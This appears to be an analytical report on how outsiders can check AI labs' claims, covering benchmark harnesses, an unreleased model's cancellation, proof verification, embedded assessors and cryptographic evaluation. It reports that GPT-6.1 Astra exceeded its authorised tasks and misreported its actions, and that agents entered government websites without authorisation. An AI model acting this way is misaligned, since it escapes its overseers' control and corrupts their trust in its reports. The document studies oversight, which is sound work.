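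OpenAI had been arguing for the second method since July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the benchmark. OpenAI explained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the history once it passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens.

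ARC Prize tested Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort. The table rounds the costs to the nearest $100.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
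| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

ARC Prize verified both scores by running the tests itself on games it had kept back, under conditions it describes and labels. The standard score shows how Astra compares with other companies' models when all of them get the same minimal help. ARC Prize keeps this score because it thinks a truly general AI should be able to win under those conditions. The Provider Adapter score shows what Astra can do with the memory features OpenAI built for it, so it is the better guide for customers who will use them. Relying on it requires some trust in OpenAI, because ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning the model carries between moves.

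The harness mattered more than the effort setting. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the standard harness by 34 points. Runs with more effort tended to cost less, probably because a model that understands a game finishes it in fewer moves.

OpenAI's launch table listed Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, and many news reports, including one by The Next Web, repeated the comparison. But Sol's score came from the standard harness, while Astra's came from OpenAI's preferred settings. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, so a fair comparison gives a gain of 55 points instead of 92. The nearest figure for Sol with OpenAI's preferred settings is 38.3% on the public games, about 60 points below Astra, though Astra was tested on different games. Astra was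 a very large improvement by any of these measures, but part of the 92-point gain came from the harness.

All twelve runs exceeded ARC Prize's own $10,000 limit, with the cheapest costing about $17,300. Together they cost about $358,000 at retail prices. ARC Prize may have paid less because it accepts free credits from labs, but an outsider repeating the tests would have to pay full price.

This case is more favourable to OpenAI than o3's, because any developer can use the API to switch on the settings behind Astra's highest score, which also cost less to achieve than the lower one. The highest o3 score came from a setting that no customer could buy, at thousands of dollars a puzzle.

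### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI confirmed it the same day. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

Jain said the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised task and one of whether it reported its actions accurately, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026). *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that the model was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back for instructions.

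Jain said that the model had also become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this improvement against the model's unauthorised behaviour (Associated Press, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) cites the Journal's report that people expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially in work without human help. Persistence may have contributed to the unauthorised behaviour, since an agent that keeps trying has more chances to look for a way around a restriction.

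A week before the decision to hold back GPT-6.1, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorisation. Associated Press described the release as delayed, while other outlets called it cancelled. OpenAI skipped GPT-6.1 and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*.

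Cost explains much of OpenAI's decision to withdraw GPT-4.5 and probably played some part in Meta's decision to abandon Behemoth. GPT-6.1 does not fit this pattern. OpenAI described it as an advance on a model it was already selling at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and none of the reports mentions cost or a shortage of chips. OpenAI says it dropped the stronger model because of how it behaved.

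However, OpenAI also had some commercial reasons to cancel the release. Customers do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. OpenAI's monitors also stop a task in the API when they detect possible unauthorised behaviour, so a model that strayed more often would have left more customers with unfinished work. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra only 25 days earlier, so it gave up only an improvement to its best product.

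### What outsiders can confirm about a cancellation

Outsiders can confirm that GPT-6.1 did not go on sale in October and that a named official gave a reason. A forum post about the September launch, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, is some evidence that the model existed well before the news broke. It mentioned version 6.1 and said that most of its training could take place within a week.

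Outsiders cannot confirm the test results because, when OpenAI announced the decision, it did not publish scores for the two evaluations, the number of tasks or any examples of the deception. It also gave no benchmark scores to support the claim that the model was more capable. In the last nine days of September, OpenAI expanded the GPT-6 Astra system card to cover two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and a set of agents called dots, but the card's change log has no entry for GPT-6.1.

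Without figures, "worse than its predecessor" could describe a small decline or a large one. GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around a blocked action in one of OpenAI's tests and never attacked an unauthorised target in another. If either was among the tests that GPT-6.1 failed, a single lapse would have been enough to make it worse than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI wrote these tests, so even a published score would be hard to interpret without the tasks and the grading rules.

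It seems unlikely that OpenAI used safety as an excuse to hide a model that was disappointing or too expensive. Anthropic's warning that Mythos Preview was too good at hacking also advertised the model, but OpenAI gained much less from telling customers, just before its annual developer conference, that its newest model was deceptive. The training pause a week earlier also suggests that the company was having real trouble keeping its agents within bounds. However, AI executives were due at the White House the day after the cancellation, and citing safety would have helped OpenAI look responsible.

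Now that GPT-6.2 has been released, outsiders can test whether it keeps to its task and describes its actions honestly. But good results would not show how badly GPT-6.1 had done, or whether OpenAI had repaired GPT-6.1 or started again from an earlier checkpoint. To compare the two, outsiders would need access to the cancelled model. Only OpenAI could give it, perhaps to the outside assessors it agreed to admit in November.

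## Judging an unreleased model by work that others can check

Outsiders would have to run GPT-6.1 to learn how often it exceeds its instructions, but they can check some claims about an unreleased model without access to it. If a lab announces that its model has split 8,051 into the prime factors 83 and 97, anyone can check by multiplying them. Finding the factors by trying one prime after another takes 23 divisions, while the check takes one multiplication, and the difference grows quickly with the size of the number. Checking a proof or an attack on a code can also take far less work than finding one.

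Anthropic offered evidence of this kind for Claude Mythos Preview in July 2026, when it reported that the model, working with one researcher, had found a mathematical attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers could judge the attack without the model. They withdrew HAWK the next day, according to PostQuantum.com (September 2026) in "RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260".

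Outsiders can check a result only after the lab publishes it. In September 2026, OpenAI told reporters that an internal model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", or produce infinite values from a smooth start. The Next Web reported that about 10,000 agents had worked on the problem for 88 hours, but that OpenAI had not published the proof. OpenAI later posted a paper and a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Anyone could then check the proof, although Quanta Magazine notes that the public could not use the model. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that producing and checking the Lean version took another 17 hours, and that the published result was narrower than the announcement had suggested.

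### Two gold-level scores at the 2025 Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives school students six problems over two days, with four and a half hours each day. Each written proof earns up to seven points. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that an unreleased model had scored 35 of the 42 points, the minimum for a gold medal that year. Both models solved the first five problems and scored no points on the sixth.

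The IMO's own coordinators marked Google's answers by the same criteria as the students' (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). OpenAI had three former IMO medallists mark each proof independently and then agree on the scores, according to an announcement that Willison quotes. Both companies put their proofs online.

Thang Luong, who led Google's effort, objected that OpenAI had not followed the IMO's official marking guidelines, as TechRepublic's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?* reports. Luong worked for a competitor, and any mathematician could check OpenAI's published proofs for mistakes, as Epoch AI's reviewer did with Grok 4 Heavy's. But his objection has some force regarding the medal, because OpenAI had no points to spare. If an official marker had taken off one point for a small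 gap, OpenAI's score would have earned silver instead of gold.

The markers could not confirm how either model had produced its answers. Luong and Lockhart state that the IMO's review "does not extend to validating our system, processes, or underlying model". Readers therefore had to trust the companies' claims that the models had kept to the time limit and worked without human help. Google disclosed that it had trained its model further in multi-step reasoning and given it a collection of high-quality solutions to other problems and general hints about IMO problems. OpenAI said that its model was general-purpose and used no tools or internet. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), two of its researchers said they had extended the model's thinking time from minutes to hours. Neither Google's announcement nor the interview with OpenAI's researchers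 gives figures for the computing used or the number of candidate solutions discarded.

On August 1, Google began offering Deep Think to subscribers on its Ultra plan, but this was a different model from the one that had won gold. Willison (2025) quotes a post in which Google's Logan Kilpatrick first called it the gold-medal model, then corrected this to "a variation" that was faster and better suited to daily use. The medal model took hours over hard problems, and Google shared it only with a small group of mathematicians and academics. Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* (2025) says that the version on sale reached bronze level on the same Olympiad in the company's own tests. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, which Google paid for, puts that score at 61%, or about 26 points. OpenAI's customers had to wait longer. One of the researchers said that GPT-5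 did not include the new methods.

The matching scores also give little indication of which medal model was stronger. Epoch points out that five of the 2025 problems were easy to medium by Olympiad standards and the sixth was extremely hard. Models of quite different ability could therefore all have scored 35 points.

### The 3-SAT algorithms

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n variables can each be set to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. Each condition offers three alternatives, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Trying every combination takes about 2^n steps. Computer scientists had found faster methods, but most believed the speedup had a limit. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced the exponential time hypothesis, under which, for some constant c greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps.

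On October 26, 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm that refutes the hypothesis. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog by two computer scientists, gives the main part of its running time as

2^O(n × log log n / √(log n))

The O omits a constant factor, but the fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any c > 0. Anthropic posted its own paper soon afterwards, with an algorithm that also beats every bound of the form 2^(cn).

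Both companies published a paper and reported a Lean proof. A Lean proof can still mislead readers if the theorem is translated into Lean incorrectly. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) explains that Lean may then verify a different theorem from the intended one. For example, if the Lean definition of an algorithm counted a complete search as a single step, Lean could certify a "fast" algorithm for 3-SAT that was useless. A person therefore has to read the formal statement, though not every line of the proof. Stefan Szeider of TU Wien read OpenAI's statement and found that it expresses the intended result correctly, with a slightly weaker bound that is still low enough to refute the hypothesis (*OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*).

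Within two days of the announcement, the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes another simplification a month later. Readers can use these to check the result without relying on either company's Lean files. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT also agreed to lead a team that would check and explain OpenAI's proof. They stressed that their involvement did not certify the proof, according to *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现* (张, 2026).

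Nobody could have confirmed the result by running the program. With a billion variables, the fraction in the exponent is still about 0.9, so the algorithm would barely be faster than trying every combination, even if the hidden constant were 1. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's better version tries every combination on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The proof is strong evidence that OpenAI's model can do original mathematics, but OpenAI has not produced a faster program for real 3-SAT problems.

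According to the statement attached to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with 14 million output tokens and "no human input". Staff then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The website that hosts the paper labels the text as mainly AI-generated, with "some parts" understood by people. At the $50 per million output tokens that Anthropic charges for Fable 5, 14 million tokens would cost $700. This is a rough estimate because the internal model has no public price and the figure leaves out input tokens. The statement does not give the number of earlier runs that had failed or of other open problems the model had tried.

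In a report on OpenAI's announcement, 张 also gives October 16 as the date of OpenAI's discovery, but doesn't say how much computing it took or how many attempts failed. A fluke is less likely when two models from different companies reach the same result on the same day, though both companies may have been making a great many attempts.

### The Yang–Mills proof

OpenAI announced a physics result on the same day but handled it differently. An internal model had proved that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. The other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November.

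According to 张, the model wrote the Yang–Mills proof on September 9 and a proof covering the full theory of the strong force on September 18. OpenAI finished the formal verification on October 16. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* called the company's manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and said the company had asked outside experts how to release them. The physics group, led by the Nobel laureate David Gross, advised OpenAI to hold back the AI-generated material for the time being. The public therefore could not repeat the reported computer check of the proof on the day of the announcement.

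A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November, as Dan Kagan-Kans (November 2026) reports in "I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution". Anyone who had not seen the files had to trust both the committee and OpenAI, but that is considerably better than trusting OpenAI alone. Experts can also check what Lean cannot, such as whether the formal definitions match what physicists mean by the theory. In "Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory" (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, November 2026), the committee complained that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind the proof.

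The dates 张 gives do not show how many attempts the model had made before September 9, what they had cost, or how much people had steered it. OpenAI faced a related dispute over its Navier–Stokes result. Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on related problems, gave an account of how the work began, and OpenAI denied it. A Lean file cannot settle such a dispute because it contains the argument but no record of how the argument was produced.

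### One success and a success rate

A correct proof shows that a system succeeded at least once. A benchmark score also counts failures, so it estimates how often the system succeeds on tasks of that kind. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that it succeeds at least once in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose one lab's model solves an open problem on half of its attempts, while another lab's model solves it once in 1,000. If the first lab makes one attempt and the second makes 1,000, their chances of getting a proof are 50% and 63%. If both succeed and publish only the proof, readers cannot tell the models apart. A customer would soon notice the difference, because at $700 an attempt, a solution would cost an average of $1,400 with the first model and $700,000 with the second.

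A long list of successes has the same weakness. Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) counts 712 papers that OpenAI released on October 6. Assuming each paper solved one problem, the model's success rate would be 71% if it had tried 1,000 problems and below 1% if it had tried 100,000. Either rate would be impressive for open research problems, but a mathematician deciding whether to spend a week and several thousand dollars on one problem would want to know which was closer to the truth.

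Anthropic reported some failures in its account of a new bound connected with the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. A staff member who is not a mathematician, Jarred Sumner, asked an unreleased Claude model to attempt the hypothesis itself. It tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it coordinated about 60 copies of Claude for a day and a half and found the bound. The two sessions used 31 million output tokens. (The Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the full hypothesis in November, according to Understanding AI's "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem".)

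This is more informative than a finished proof alone, but it does not give a success rate of 1 in 651. The 650 ideas came from one session, so they were not independent attempts, and the second session succeeded at an easier goal than the one Sumner had set.

To estimate a model's success rate, a lab would have to record every run, including its budget and any human help, and decide in advance what counted as success. Suppose it made 20 independent runs at the 3-SAT problem and four succeeded. The estimate would be 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 44%, and would apply only to 3-SAT. To estimate the success rate on open problems in general, the lab would also have to choose a set of problems before it knew which ones the model could solve, and report the results for all of them. Complete records are useful even when every attempt fails. Epoch ran the commercially available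 version of Deep Think ten times on each of two problems from the 2024 Olympiad, and it never solved either. A model with a 30% chance of solving a problem would fail ten times in a row only about 3% of the time.

The 2025 Olympiad scores are better evidence of a model's success rate than the research proofs are, because outsiders chose the six problems and both companies reported that their models failed the sixth. But five successes out of six are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 36% to nearly 100%, and a lab whose model had fallen short of a gold-medal score could have kept the result private.

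## Checking a score without public access: outside assessors in the lab, and technical proofs

Counting the failed attempts behind a published score or proof requires the lab's own records. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work in their offices and read some of these records. Researchers have also designed ways for a lab to prove a score to outsiders without letting them in, but their demonstrations use much smaller models than the ones in dispute.

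### METR at Anthropic

METR has the broadest access of these assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls this access "employee-like". Anthropic says it cannot publish everything that bears on the safety of its models, because some would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Instead, it shows the material to evaluators, who publish their conclusions and whatever evidence they can share.

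According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have company equipment, workspace and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require METR to redact sensitive information in categories agreed beforehand, and it alone decides what falls into them, so even a category that looks narrow can cover a lot.

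Anthropic does not pay METR for its assessment. It did supply free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR has also received access and tokens from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Free tokens spare an evaluator the testing bill, but they leave it dependent on resources from the companies it evaluates.

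Irene Solaiman told a conference in October that evaluators need expertise in the systems they assess as well as access to them. Solaiman, whose scale of release levels dates from 2023 and who is now chief policy officer at the AI hosting company Hugging Face, added that repeating a test may require a model's weights.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

Sam Altman promised on September 12 that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators employee-level access. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations: METR; Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers; Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings; and Transluce, a nonprofit that investigates model behaviour. The table draws on Transluce's announcement and on OpenAI's descriptions of the other three, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in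 *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it assesses | What it may see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring records |
| Goodfire | Training runs, to find and fix faults | The internal workings of models |
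| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, with their raw reasoning; selected tests and transcripts |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's pilot with OpenAI lasts six weeks, starting in early December. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce takes no fee and OpenAI pays for the computing. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for further access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

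OpenAI can ask both organisations to redact confidential information. Apollo says OpenAI cannot request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and that Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo may not publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless the company formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report that. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles give a lab time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them.

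None of the four has the job of checking a mathematics or programming score. OpenAI says the first assessments focus on alignment (whether models act as their developers intend) and on safeguards. An assessor who saw the records of a benchmark run might still notice an error in a launch table.

The scope of Transluce's review fits GPT-6.1 Astra better, because OpenAI cancelled that model over its results in behavioural tests, the kind Transluce is reviewing. But Transluce has agreed not to publish results about internal-only models, so the public would learn nothing about GPT-6.1 from its report even if OpenAI showed it the model. The full report would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees the company's safety work.

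NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers think the programme falls far short of Altman's promise. Transluce itself says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz takes the same view, but welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to invite them voluntarily. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

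Outside testing of models' abilities before release predates these programmes. OpenAI has given outside organisations early checkpoints since GPT-4, and one of them, METR, measured how long a task GPT-5 could complete. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR wrote that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, but it could not say the same about its next large assessment.

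### What METR learned from Anthropic's records

Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, METR studied how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than before, and how much of the change came from AI doing the research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for models it had not released.

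METR did not rerun those benchmarks. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models, so it audited records instead. An audit can catch some things that an outside run would miss, such as a discarded result or a model that staff had been using for months before the public knew about it. But it depends on Anthropic having measured the scores properly.

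The main benchmark evidence was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also appears in the Mythos Preview system card. METR estimated that scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied other choices in the analysis, such as its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

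Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR gave two possible reasons for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later rise look too steep, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Most of the METR team nevertheless concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they said that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They based these judgments on interviews and internal records as well as the index, but were somewhat cautious about what insiders believe. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

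Readers cannot follow how METR got from the index to its conclusion. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic, which could redact any non-public information, removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". On the public evidence, the acceleration could be as small as 1.1 or 1.4 times. METR settled on a figure near 2, but outsiders cannot examine its strongest reasons for doing so.

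METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see how much they are taking on trust, and are less likely to mistake an incomplete report for a complete one. But some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

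Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is plausible, since any competitor would want to know what speeds up research at a leading lab. But the same reason applies to almost anything that would explain why a model is good, so similar redactions are likely whenever an assessor looks into an impressive result.

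Full disclosure would not have settled the question either. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to fit it together. Four days after the estimate was published, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation from it put fully self-improving AI systems less than a year away.

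### Comparing the private report with the public one

METR's access was most useful when it could compare a public statement with the private evidence for it. In August, Anthropic said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, the central estimate was just below 2 and a true figure above 2 was considered plausible. METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

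The public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it suggested a comfortable margin when there was hardly any. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

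In an earlier review, METR (2026) found a plainer mistake in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The report used a staff survey to support its claim that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research, but Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also found the survey too small and too loosely worded to be strong evidence. It still accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. For a withheld model, the lack of such reports would not be useful evidence, because the public would not have used the model.

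### Government testers

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute both test frontier models, sometimes before release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the company was among the first to sign voluntary agreements with them. Government testers can keep operating without a lab's goodwill, but under a voluntary agreement they still need the lab to give them access. They also look mainly for dangers, as the British institute did when it tested Mythos Preview's hacking skills, so their results confirm a lab's general benchmark scores only incidentally.

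The European Commission has stronger powers under the EU's AI Act. Since August 2, 2026, it can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, "The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...", August 2026). Article 92 allows the Commission to appoint independent experts and to demand access to a model through an API or other technical means, including its source code.

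These evaluations check whether a company obeys the Act and investigate serious risks. The Commission might rerun a benchmark during one, but the Act does not give it the job of checking the scores that labs publish at launch. Its power over withheld models is also doubtful. The Next Web reported in "EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports" (October 2026) that some lawyers argue an exemption for research puts a lab's internal testing outside the law. If they are right, a lab could publish scores for a model it never sold in Europe, and the Commission could not insist on testing it.

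### A fingerprint of the weights

Technical methods aim to give readers evidence they can check themselves, so that they don't have to rely on an assessor or official who has seen the evidence. Most begin with a cryptographic commitment. The lab publishes a hash of the model's weights, much as Anthropic published hashes of its reports of unrepaired software flaws. The lab then cannot pass off another model as the one it committed to.

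Hashing even two trillion weights, about the size of Llama 4 Behemoth, would take only around half an hour at one byte per weight and a gigabyte a second. But a published hash doesn't show how the model performs, so a lab could publish a genuine hash next to an invented score, and nobody without the weights could tell.

The hash becomes useful once someone trustworthy connects it to a test. An assessor inside a lab could hash the checkpoint, run the benchmark and publish the hash with the score. If the lab later sold a model under the same name, a second assessor could hash that model and compare the two. OpenAI had to confirm to the ARC Prize Foundation that the o3 it released was not the o3 from December. With hashes of both versions, the foundation could have established this without asking.

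### Proving an answer without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof can make the same connection without an assessor. It shows a reader that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the secret behind it. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies this to benchmark scores. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that a reader can check without exchanging messages with the person who made it.

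A tiny example shows the idea. Suppose a "model" has two secret weights, a and b, and answers every question x with a × x + b. The lab's weights are 3 and 2. It publishes their hash and reports that the model answers 17 when x is 5. Many other pairs of weights would also give 17, such as 2 and 7. The proof establishes that the lab knows a pair that gives 17 and also matches the published hash. When x is 10, the same weights give 32, and the lab could not make a valid proof for any other answer. (A reader could discover two small weights by hashing every likely pair, but guessing billions of weights is hopeless.)

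For a real model, the procedure has five steps.

1. The lab converts the model to a standard file format, and software turns its operations into a circuit, a fixed list of arithmetic steps. The software also produces a proving key for the lab and a verification key for the public.

2. The lab runs the benchmark in the ordinary way and saves each question with the model's answer.

3. For each question, the lab uses the proving key and the secret weights to compute a proof. This is the expensive step.

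4. The lab publishes the results. For question number i, the record is (xᵢ, f(xᵢ), π, H(W)), where xᵢ is the question, f(xᵢ) is the model's answer, π is the proof and H(W) is the hash of the weights W. Anyone can check the proofs, confirm that the hash never changes, and mark the answers.

5. Later, a customer who doubts that the lab is still using the same model can send back an answer and demand a proof for it. If the lab cannot produce one with the same hash, it has failed the challenge.

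Customers can challenge a random sample of answers instead of every one. Suppose a lab secretly uses a cheaper model for 10% of requests. The chance that 29 randomly chosen challenges all miss the substitution is 0.9^29, or about 5%. The lab can answer customers immediately and compute any proof afterwards, so the method does not have to slow the service.

The published answers could help a competitor train a copy of the model. South and colleagues describe a further proof that reveals only the final score, but it takes more computing, and someone has to check the scoring code. The proofs also reveal the model's general architecture, which a lab that redacts its training details would probably want to keep secret.

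Scoring the model's output is another difficulty. Anyone can compare multiple-choice answers with the key, but a programming benchmark also requires running the code the model wrote, and in a test of an agent, the model exchanges hundreds of messages with other software. A proof about the weights would show that the model produced its messages, but not that the harness, the software that runs the test, had passed on genuine replies, unless the lab extended the proof to cover that software too.

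### What a proof costs

South and colleagues demonstrated the method on small models. One classified handwritten digits, and the proofs for its whole test set, together with the verification key, took up less than 100 megabytes. They also produced proofs for some outputs of small language models on a sample of programming problems. These models were built with nanoGPT, software designed to replicate GPT-2. Their method requires a separate proof for every token a language model generates, so long answers take a great deal of computing. The lab can compute these proofs in parallel to save time, but this doesn't reduce the total computing required.

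Other researchers have designed proofs specifically for larger models. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) reported in *zkLLM* that they could prove one inference of a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. That was a large advance, but the model was less than a fifth the size of Llama 3 70B.

The o3-preview test suggests that such proofs are far from practical for a disputed frontier score. The expensive run used 1,024 samples on each of 100 semi-private puzzles, or 102,400 in total. If each sample took 15 minutes to prove, one machine would need almost three years. The actual time would be far longer, because a sample averaged about 56,000 tokens and o3-preview probably had far more than 13 billion weights.

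Proofs therefore make an expensive model more expensive to check, since the lab has to pay for the proof as well as the run. The twelve-puzzle audit of o3-preview would already cost about $55,000. If a proof cost 100 times as much as the answer, a factor chosen only for illustration, the bill would exceed $5 million. But the lab would pay it only once. Checking a finished proof takes little computing, so thousands of sceptics could verify the score for almost nothing, whereas today each would have to buy a new run.

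### Tests inside secure hardware

Secure hardware allows a check that takes much less computation but requires some trust in the company that makes the chips. Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter its contents. The chip computes a hash of whatever the owner loads there and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. This signed statement is called an attestation.

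For a benchmark, the lab and an auditor would first agree on the test software. The lab would load its encrypted weights into the chip's sealed area and the auditor would load the questions, and neither would see what the other had loaded. The chip would run the test and sign a statement containing the score and the hashes of the weights, questions and software. Readers could check the signature against the manufacturer's public records.

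Schnabl and colleagues (2025) proposed this arrangement in *Attestable Audits* and built a prototype that ran standard benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1. The extra computing can be small because the chip's main added task is encrypting data on its way in and out. In tests by Zhu and colleagues (2024), the secure mode on Nvidia's H100 chips slowed most typical requests to a language model by only a few percent.

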